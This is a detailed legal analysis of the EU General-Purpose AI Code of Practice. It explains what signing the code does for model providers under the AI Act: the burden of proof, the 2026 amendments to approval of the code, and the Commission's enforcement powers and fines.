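# Why companies sign voluntary AI codes, and what signing does for them under the EU AI Act

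## What the AI Act requires of model providers, and what the code covers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the code") is a voluntary document that sets out how companies supplying general-purpose AI models in the European Union can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds these companies whether or not they sign the code. Signing is one recognised way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign must show it by other means.

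Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or the diagnostic software in a medical device. Chapter V concerns the models these systems are built on. The Act places duties on the company that developed a model because many product makers may build on it, and they need to understand it to use it well and to meet their own obligations. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office, which it set up in January 2024. The AI Office has no separate legal standing, so the Act's references to it are references to the Commission. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

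### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. This definition has no numerical threshold, so developers could not easily tell whether a given model is covered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, abbreviated FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose to count operations because the total rises with both model size and the amount of training data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable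 values that a model learns) on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ operations.

The computation threshold is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training used ten times the threshold, and a model below the threshold is still covered if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. By July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the threshold and another 126 that possibly did, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

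A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based, although a company outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. Offering the model through a programming interface, as a download or inside an app counts as placing it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, purely internal use also counts if the company runs the model in processes that are essential to a service it sells to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns against assuming that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

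Most companies that adapt someone else's model don't have to meet the Act's requirements for model providers. In the Commission's view, they become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and even then they need to document only their own changes.

### When a model counts as posing systemic risk

Chapter V sets a second, stricter tier of obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. A model falls into this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to such models, on its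 own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their use of computing power well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to give notice then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

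A provider can contest the presumption in the same notification, but it bears the burden of proof. It might submit test results showing that its model lags behind the leading models. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of what the law requires of such a model, not as grounds for exempting it. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

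People disagree about whether 10²⁵ is still the right threshold. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. Reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, and that tens of further models were likely to cross the threshold within months. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that the figure was still 10²⁵ after lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The legal definition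 refers to "the most advanced models", a standard that rises as the technology improves. As long as the number stays fixed, more and more providers will pass it with models that are nowhere near the frontier, and will have to either accept the heavier duties or argue that the duties should not apply to them.

### The duties and the three chapters

Article 53 lists the duties of all providers, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the Article 53 duties, and the third, on safety and security, covers those in Article 55.

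| Duty | Article | Who carries it | Where the code covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the AI Office on request | 53(1)(a) | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Transparency chapter |
| Information for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Transparency chapter |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | All providers | Copyright chapter |
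| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | All providers | Nowhere: a mandatory template applies |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | 55(1)(a) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter |
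| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 55(1)(d) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter |

The first two duties differ mainly in who receives the information. The file for the AI Office describes the model's architecture, training process, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider has to supply this file only on request, but must offer product makers their information without being asked. The Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, on which a provider can record what both duties require. Providers are exempt from both duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the trained parameters), architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

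The AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must identify and respect any reservation of rights, by which copyright holders can refuse to let others mine their works for data. Open-source developers are not exempt from this duty. The code's Copyright chapter offers practical ways to draw up and apply such a policy.

The code does not cover the public summary of training content. Article 53 requires the summary to follow a template from the AI Office, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes that template as mandatory and the code as voluntary. A company therefore has to complete the template whether it signs every chapter of the code, some of them or none. The code also leaves out some procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk and appointing a representative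 in the EU.

The Safety and Security chapter adds the most detail because Article 55 is so brief. The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't specify how. Under the code, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risk, and a Model Report. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it sends both to the AI Office. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run and expects providers to continue assessing risk for as long as the model is in use.

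Commitment 8 of that chapter shows the level of detail. It covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, which Article 55 does not address. Signatories must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the arrangement in their Framework. They must then give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. These requirements are still open to interpretation. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of how providers should read Commitment 8, with a checklist for the part that most needed clarification.

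### How the code came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed that. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each drafted rules for these models, but neither suggested a code of practice.

The idea of using codes seems to have come from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 they circulated an informal paper opposing binding and "un-tested" rules for these models and calling instead for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Codes of practice then entered the Act during the final negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. Those talks left no public record, so the link to the paper is inferred from timing and similarity. The result was a compromise. The three governments did not prevent binding duties, but the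 detail of how to meet them went into a code that companies could help write and were free not to sign.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and received 427 submissions to a public consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September. Independent experts appointed by the Commission chaired four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk, with one each for identification and assessment, technical mitigation, and internal governance. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments from companies, civil society groups, academics and others after each one.

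The code grew from 36 pages in its first draft to 66 in its second. The third draft contained eighteen commitments, sixteen of them only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it split transparency, copyright and safety into separate documents. The final version kept that split, and its three chapters have different authors and styles. The split later mattered because the Commission has accepted a signature on a single chapter.

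The chairs missed the May deadline by more than two months. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules, which gave companies a reason to stay in the talks. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed after publication that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

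### The timetable

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model that reached the EU market on or after that date. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to investigate and fine providers began. In the year between, the AI Office concentrated on helping providers comply.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. It is not always clear which models qualify for this deadline, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model. A version released in 2026 could therefore still count as an old model if it comes from a training run whose first product reached the market before 2 August 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to determine which deadline applies to each of their models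 and record their reasoning.

The three dates for general-purpose models did not change when the EU delayed other parts of the AI Act in 2026. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. These are AI systems used in listed sensitive areas or built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for the products.

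## What a signature changes in law

A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and the European Commission can still find that the company has broken the Act. Whether there is a presumption affects who has to prove their case when a company and the AI Office disagree.

Article 53(4) sets the rules on proof for the duties of all providers, and Article 55(2) sets them for the extra duties of providers of models with systemic risk. The two paragraphs have almost the same wording. Lawmakers changed neither when they amended the Act in July 2026, although they rewrote part of Article 56, which governs the codes.

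### Three ways to demonstrate compliance

Under Article 53(4), in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Using a code is therefore optional. A provider that uses one can offer this as evidence of compliance, but the provision does not oblige the Commission to find that evidence sufficient.

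Complying with a harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than signing a code. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and the Commission then publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that complies with one gains a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission must treat the provider as meeting its duties, to the extent the standard covers them, unless the Commission can show otherwise.

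Providers that use neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. They choose their own measures and must explain why these satisfy the Act.

The wording on alternative means of compliance is flawed because it applies to providers that do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a standard. On a literal reading, a company that fully followed the code would still have to prove alternative means if it had not followed a standard, which would make the code useless. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) instead asks for alternative means only from providers that do not adhere to the code.

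The legal benefit under Article 53(4) comes from adherence, meaning that the company does what the code sets out. The article does not mention signing. By signing, a company announces that it intends to adhere, but if it then ignores the code, it has no adherence to rely on. According to the European Commission, the form must be signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, and the company can withdraw at any time.

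The legal position of a company that follows the code without signing it is less clear. The Act's wording seems to let such a company rely on the code, but the European Commission asks providers that have not signed to report how they intend to comply, apparently even if their practices match the code.

### Why no standard is available yet

No company can use the route that carries the presumption of conformity, because no harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models has appeared. The Commission seems not to have requested one. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers wrote that the standards bodies' discussions of these models were early and mostly informal in April 2025.

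The 2026 amendment did little to speed this up. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to request new standards "without undue delay", but only for the rules on high-risk AI systems and the product-safety laws that apply alongside them, not for model providers' duties.

If a standard is late or unsatisfactory, Article 41 allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications" through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts an existing law into effect. According to the Commission's guidelines, it can do this only after it has requested a standard and not received a satisfactory one in time.

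The code is meant to fill the gap until standards arrive, and the guidelines call it a temporary tool. The Act leaves some doubt about how the code's role would end. If the first standard covered only technical documentation, the presumption would extend only to that duty. But the time limit on relying on codes has no such restriction, so a literal reader could conclude that the whole code had lost its effect. It makes more sense to apply the limit one duty at a time. Otherwise a narrow standard would stop providers from using the code to prove compliance with duties that no standard covered.

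### Why following the code creates no presumption

The wording of Article 53(4) suggests that adhering to a code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. The article mentions that presumption in its sentence on standards but not in its sentence on codes. The Commission read the difference as deliberate, stating in its guidelines that complying with a standard brings the presumption, "as opposed to adherence to a code of practice".

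In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which had also passed the AI Act, confirmed in recital 41 of the amending regulation that codes have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law's purpose and do not create rights or duties themselves, but EU courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 41 cites Article 54(2), which concerns a provider's representative in the EU, but the correct reference must be Article 55(2).

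The code's objectives, in the text hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, also include a disclaimer that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". This is weaker than recital 41. Evidence that is not conclusive can still shift the burden of proof, since the other side can usually rebut a legal presumption. The disclaimer alone would therefore have left room for a presumption that the Commission could overturn, but recital 41 rules out even a rebuttable presumption.

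The Act does not protect signatories from liability, and a company that follows every measure in the code can still be found to have broken the law. Some commentators have nonetheless described the code as if it carried a presumption. In Wharton business school's *EU AI Act Update* (2025), Jon Iwry wrote that companies which don't sign must meet the Act's requirements "without the benefit of a presumption of compliance". The article also compares the code to a "safe harbor", the American term for a rule that protects a company from liability if it behaves in a specified way. Iwry was right that non-signatories have to explain more about how they comply.

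In a Verfassungsblog article published while the code was still in draft, Ebers similarly predicted that following it would bring a presumption of conformity, but only once the Commission had adopted it through an implementing act. Ebers cited the second sentences of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), but these refer only to harmonised standards, and nothing in the Act extended them to a code that the Commission had adopted.

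The mistake is easy to make because companies are used to European product-safety law, where following a technical document earns them a presumption of conformity. The code serves the same practical purpose until such a document exists, and the Act deals with both in the same paragraph. Law firms have tended to be more careful. *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, says only that the code's measures can "help demonstrate compliance". Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) covers a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, which the Commission assesses under the same procedure. It advises that signing that code creates no "genuine presumption of conformity", and that authorities can find violations even where a company has complied with it.

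### What counts as an approved code

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that does not adhere to an "approved" code must show that it complies by other means. Until 2026 the Act did not make clear who had to approve the code. Article 56(6) contained two procedures. In the first, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published their view of its adequacy. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, after consulting a committee of national representatives.

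The wording of Article 56(6) favoured the view that approval meant an implementing act, because it used the word "approve" only in the part about that act. Ebers took this view and wrote that the code would have no effect without one. For a time, the Commission wrote something similar in its published answers, explaining that approval by implementing act would give the code general validity and that adherence would then become a means of demonstrating compliance. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described approval differently, as something the AI Office and the Board could grant "via an adequacy decision".

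The Commission never adopted an implementing act for this code. If the Act had required one, the signatures companies gave in the summer of 2025 would have had no legal effect, and every signatory would have had to prove compliance by alternative means.

Before the amendment, one of the two law professors who drafted the Copyright chapter argued that an adequacy assessment was enough. The EU's data protection law separates a supervisory authority's approval of a code from a later Commission decision to give it general validity, and the AI Act's drafters seem to have borrowed from that model. The structure of Article 56(6) also fitted this reading, in which a code with modest legal effects needed only an assessment, while the greater step of general validity needed a formal act.

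The same professor thought that general validity would have had drastic consequences, because the code would have become the only set of rules by which any provider, signatory or not, could demonstrate compliance. This reading was open to challenge, since the Act did not state it and Article 53(4) allowed alternative means of demonstrating compliance, with no exception for codes with general validity. Still, it gave companies that stayed out of the code a reason for concern, because the Commission might have been able to make a voluntary document compulsory in practice.

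The Commission used the adequacy procedure and published its assessment on 1 August 2025, the day before model providers' duties began to apply. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025), the Commission concluded that the code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It noted that the code lacked formal performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate", but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for the time being. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code* records that the AI Board's confirmation was to come in a separate assessment.

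The Commission and the Board assessed whether the code's commitments cover the Act's duties, but did not examine whether any signatory was keeping those commitments. A company can cite the assessments to show that the code is a suitable standard for compliance, but it still has to show that its own conduct meets it.

The amending regulation then settled the dispute over approval by replacing all of Article 56(6). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

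| Question | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code is adequate? | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Can the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity? | Yes | No |
| What does a provider need before it can rely on a code? | Disputed: an adequacy assessment or an implementing act | An adequacy assessment, according to recital 41 |
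| Can the Commission impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate? | Yes | Yes |

Lawmakers explained the change in recital 41. A code creates no presumption of conformity, so they considered it not strictly necessary for the Commission to approve one by implementing act. They added that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The amendment left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The word can now plausibly refer only to the adequacy assessment, the only procedure left in Article 56(6) by which anyone could approve a code. The amendment also reduced the role of the member states. The AI Board used to share responsibility for the assessment and now advises the Commission, which must give the Board's opinion great weight but can depart from it.

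### Whether the Commission can still impose common rules

Although the Commission can no longer give a successful code general validity, it can still replace one that fails. Article 56(9) allows it to adopt common rules on how providers must carry out their duties under Articles 53 and 55. These rules would apply to all providers, including non-signatories. They are separate from the common specifications in Article 41, which replace a missing standard.

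The Commission can use its power under Article 56(9) if a code was not finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office assesses a code and finds it inadequate. The deadline was met. Because the sentence in Article 56(9) opens with that deadline, a company might argue that it limits the whole power and that the Commission has lost it. The more natural reading applies the date only to finalising a code. The amended Article 56(6) supports this reading because it requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives. On this reading, the Commission could still step in if the code were later found to have become inadequate.

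Lawmakers also kept a similar power for codes on labelling AI-generated content, with no date attached. This suggests they wanted to simplify the approval of good codes and still have a remedy for bad ones.

If the Commission found the code inadequate, signatories would presumably have to prove their compliance by other means until common rules appeared, because Recital 41 lets companies rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Nothing suggests that the Commission is planning such a finding. The AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years, and it can propose updates for signatories to consider without declaring the current text inadequate.

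### How codes work under two other EU laws

The AI Act's approach resembles that of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. Under the GDPR, associations of companies can draw up codes of conduct for a data protection authority to approve. A company that follows an approved code can cite this as part of its evidence of compliance, but it is not presumed to comply, and the authority still judges each case on its facts. The Commission can also give some GDPR codes general validity, a power it no longer has under the AI Act.

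GDPR codes and the AI code differ mainly in who writes them and who checks that companies follow them. Industry bodies draft GDPR codes, and accredited monitoring bodies supervise the private companies that join them. The Commission organised the drafting of the AI code, judged the code adequate, and now monitors adherence and enforces the duties that the code is supposed to satisfy. The code is therefore a better guide to the regulator's thinking than an industry document would be. A signatory's main evidence of compliance also depends on the Commission's judgement that the code is adequate, which it can revise.

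The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, also provides for voluntary codes of conduct. The Commission and a board of national regulators must assess whether these codes meet their aims and publish their conclusions, a requirement worded much like Article 56(6) of the AI Act before the amendment. Lawmakers added in a recital that joining a code and carrying it out should not in itself lead to a presumption of compliance. Recital 41 of the 2026 regulation therefore brought the AI Act explicitly into line with the approach lawmakers had already taken in the Digital Services Act.

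### One disputed evaluation under each route

A hypothetical dispute shows how the routes differ. A company is about to release a model with systemic risk and tests whether it could help someone break into computer networks. The testers give the model one attempt at each task. It usually fails, so the company concludes that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office suspects that the model would succeed with several attempts and better software tools, which a determined attacker would give it. Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluations that follow standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", and the two sides disagree about whether this evaluation did.

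Suppose first that a harmonised standard existed and that it accepted tests with a single attempt. The company would produce its records to show that it had followed the standard. The Commission would then have to treat the evaluation as sufficient unless it could prove otherwise, so the company would win if the evidence were evenly balanced. The Commission might offer evidence that single attempts badly underestimate what such models can do, or it might argue that the standard did not cover such tests.

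If the company has signed the code, it has to show that it carried out the evaluation as the Safety and Security chapter describes. Its main document would be the Model Report, in which signatories explain how they assessed and reduced systemic risk. The AI Office would start by comparing the evaluation with the chapter. If the company had fallen short of the code, it would have to justify the evaluation without relying on the code.

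If the company had followed the code, it would have a strong argument, because the Commission itself found that the code adequately covers Article 55. The Commission would look inconsistent if it condemned a practice that the code plainly allowed. But it could still conclude that a single attempt was below the state of the art, without first having to overcome a presumption of conformity. The risk to the company grows as the code ages, because testing methods can improve considerably between reviews.

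A company using alternative means must justify its method from scratch, describing what its testers did and explaining why one attempt per task was enough to satisfy Article 55. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with those in the code, so the company would probably also have to explain any point on which its test was less demanding than the code's. Because the Act requires the company to demonstrate compliance, evenly balanced evidence would not be enough.

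The outcome of an evenly balanced case is hardest to predict for a company that followed the code, because its adherence counts in its favour but the Act does not specify by how much. Whichever route a company takes, failing to demonstrate compliance is not quite the same as being proven to have infringed the Act, and the Commission would presumably have to prove an infringement before it could impose a fine. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) do not specify how the company's task of demonstrating compliance relates to the Commission's task of proving an infringement, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule on the point.

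### Whether the code is "part of EU law"

Ebers also argued that the Court of Justice would regard the code as "part of EU law", as it does harmonised standards. The professor who helped draft the Copyright chapter reached the same conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the adequacy assessment gave the code legal effect and so brought it into EU law. If they are right, the Court could interpret the code authoritatively, and the drafters would have had to respect the rule of law in both their procedure and the code's content.

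Ebers thought the third draft failed on both counts. The Act contains few rules for drafting a code, and Verfassungsblog's article criticised the lack of formal safeguards in so large a process. It also objected that the draft added new duties, such as having outside evaluators assess a model with systemic risk before release. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators.

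The comparison with standards is only partly convincing. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective crushed stone in an Irish building, the Court held that a harmonised standard was part of EU law, partly because the standard determined whether a product benefited from a presumption of conformity. That reason does not apply to the code, and recital 41 has made this clearer than it was when Ebers wrote. The Court also cited the Commission's control over how standards are made, which fits the code better because the AI Office ran the drafting. The Court could therefore rule either way on whether the code is part of EU law, but the case for including the code is weaker than for standards.

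Even if the Court accepted the code as part of EU law, the code would not become binding. EU law includes non-binding recommendations and opinions, and the Commission issued its adequacy finding as an opinion. Signing would still give companies no presumption of conformity, and companies that had not signed could still comply by other means.

The Commission could still enforce only the duties in the Act. Suppose a measure in the code went further than Article 55, as Ebers believed the draft's rule on outside evaluators did. A signatory that skipped the measure would have departed from the code and could no longer use the code as evidence of compliance on that point. It would have broken the law only if its evaluation also fell short of Article 55's requirements.

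## What signatories gain when the Commission enforces the rules

Adhering to the code creates no presumption of conformity, so its value depends heavily on how the European Commission treats companies that adhere. The Commission has promised them narrower checks, more trust, and patience while they put the code into practice. It has also warned other companies to expect more questions. These promises are statements of policy. The AI Act itself provides only one advantage, which concerns the size of fines. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines or formal proceedings against model providers, so the promises have not yet been tested in a serious dispute.

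### What the Commission has promised

The European Commission makes most of these promises in its *General FAQ*. For providers that adhere to the code, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence". To check how such a company manages systemic risk, an official would presumably start with the commitments in the Safety and Security chapter and see whether the company had carried them out. The company can prepare because it has the text in advance. But the Commission has not promised to limit its questions to the code, and some duties, such as the public summary of training content, fall outside it.

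The FAQ also mentions "increased trust" from the Commission and others, on the grounds that companies following the code are open about the measures they take. It does not explain what officials would do differently as a result, so trust is hard to count as a separate benefit.

The Commission warns that providers which don't adhere to the code "may" receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. It does not promise signatories fewer requests for information, so they benefit only in comparison with providers that don't adhere. Part of that benefit is a matter of timing, since signatories send the AI Office documents such as the Model Report without waiting for a formal request.

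According to the FAQ, if a company does not implement the whole code immediately after signing, the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider that the company has broken its commitments. The AI Office will assume good faith and help the company adhere to the code. One example is the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter, which can take time to build.

This leniency applies to the code and does not suspend Articles 53 and 55. The Commission justified it by noting that the code had only just appeared, and set no end date. That reason was much weaker by August 2026, when the power to impose fines began. A company that signs in 2027 could argue that the code is new to it, but by then it would have had well over a year to read the text.

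The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 contain some of the same promises. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final version added the focus on adherence and the warning about extra requests, and the Commission may treat adherence as a mitigating factor when it sets fines. A summary from the British technology-law society SCL, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, adds that the AI Office would help all providers to comply, but "especially" signatories.

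| Promise | Where it appears | Does it bind the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement will focus on adherence to the code | FAQ and guidelines | Only weakly: a court might expect reasons for a departure from the guidelines |
| Companies that adhere will enjoy more trust | FAQ | No |
| Companies that don't adhere may receive more requests | FAQ and guidelines | No |
| The AI Office will assume good faith while signatories implement the code | FAQ | Probably not, because of the qualified wording |
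| Commitments under a code count when the Commission sets a fine | Article 101 of the Act | Yes, but the Act does not specify how much they count |

### Whether a company could rely on the FAQ in court

If a signatory followed the code and the Commission still investigated it as closely as a company that had refused to sign, the signatory might invoke the protection of legitimate expectations. Under this general principle of EU law, an authority that has given someone a clear assurance may not go back on it to that person's disadvantage. The EU courts apply the principle strictly. The assurance must be precise, unconditional and consistent, come from an authorised and reliable source, and comply with the law.

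The FAQ would probably pass the test of authority, since the Commission publishes it and the AI Office would carry out the promises. It is less likely to pass the test of precision. A company cannot tell from a promise to "focus" on adherence which questions the Commission will not ask, and a promise of increased trust is too vague for a judge to enforce. The statements about extra requests and good faith are not unconditional, because they depend on the words "may" and "not necessarily".

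The Commission can also change the answers on its website whenever it likes, as it did with its answer on how a code gains approval. A company that intends to rely on an answer should at least keep a dated copy. Even then, it could not expect the Commission to overlook a breach of the Act, because an official assurance cannot cancel a legal duty.

The guidelines give a company a better argument. They are not binding either, but the European Commission approved their content in a formal Communication. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a heating-pipe cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. In *Kotnik* (2016), a case on Slovenian bank rescues, the Court confirmed that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will decide cases.

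Those guidelines were much more specific than a promise to focus on adherence. The first set gave a method for calculating fines, and the second gave the conditions for approving state aid to banks. Even so, the companies in *Dansk Rørindustri* failed to persuade the Court that they could expect the Commission to keep fines at their previous level. A signatory could therefore probably make the Commission explain an unusually harsh approach, but it would struggle to stop an investigation. The argument would be most useful in a dispute over the amount of a fine, where the company could also cite Article 101. The EU courts have not ruled on any of the promises about the code.

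### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission described its formal powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* before it began using them. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These powers apply to signatories and non-signatories alike.

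A request for information under Article 91 is the mildest of the Commission's enforcement measures. But the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the provider's model meets every requirement.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the procedural rules. Evaluators may use the ordinary programming interface, but the Commission can also demand the source code, the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The access may match or exceed what the provider's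 own employees have, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation. When checking their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous twelve months. The provider can submit written concerns about an expert but has no veto.

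For a company that treats its weights as its most valuable secret, an evaluation of this kind is much more intrusive than a questionnaire. The FAQ's warning that companies that don't adhere to the code may face more requests for access may therefore matter more than its warning about requests for information.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require corrective measures, from steps to comply with the Act to a recall of the model. Before doing so, it can open a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by a formal decision, whereas the commitments in the code remain voluntary after a company signs.

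The implementing regulation adds an emergency power. The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one. A company subject to such an order might argue that the Act gave the Commission no authority to create this power, because the Commission based the regulation on provisions for setting out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards.

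### How large a fine can be

The upper limit is in European Commission's *Article 101*, the official online version of the provision. A fine may not exceed 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If *T* is annual turnover, the limit is:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
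|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. Article 101 contains no reduced limit for small companies, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. A start-up therefore risks a larger fine, relative to its size, than one of the largest developers.

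The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act's relevant provisions, mishandled a request for documents or information, failed to carry out a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. The last three grounds concern cooperation with the Commission, and following the code would not excuse a company that refused to cooperate.

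### How commitments under the code affect a fine

When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Article 101 also requires it to take into account commitments that the provider made under Article 93(3) or "in relevant codes of practice". Because this requirement is in the Act, it is the only enforcement advantage of signing that the Commission cannot withdraw by changing its website. If the Commission ignored a signatory's commitments altogether, the company could raise this in court.

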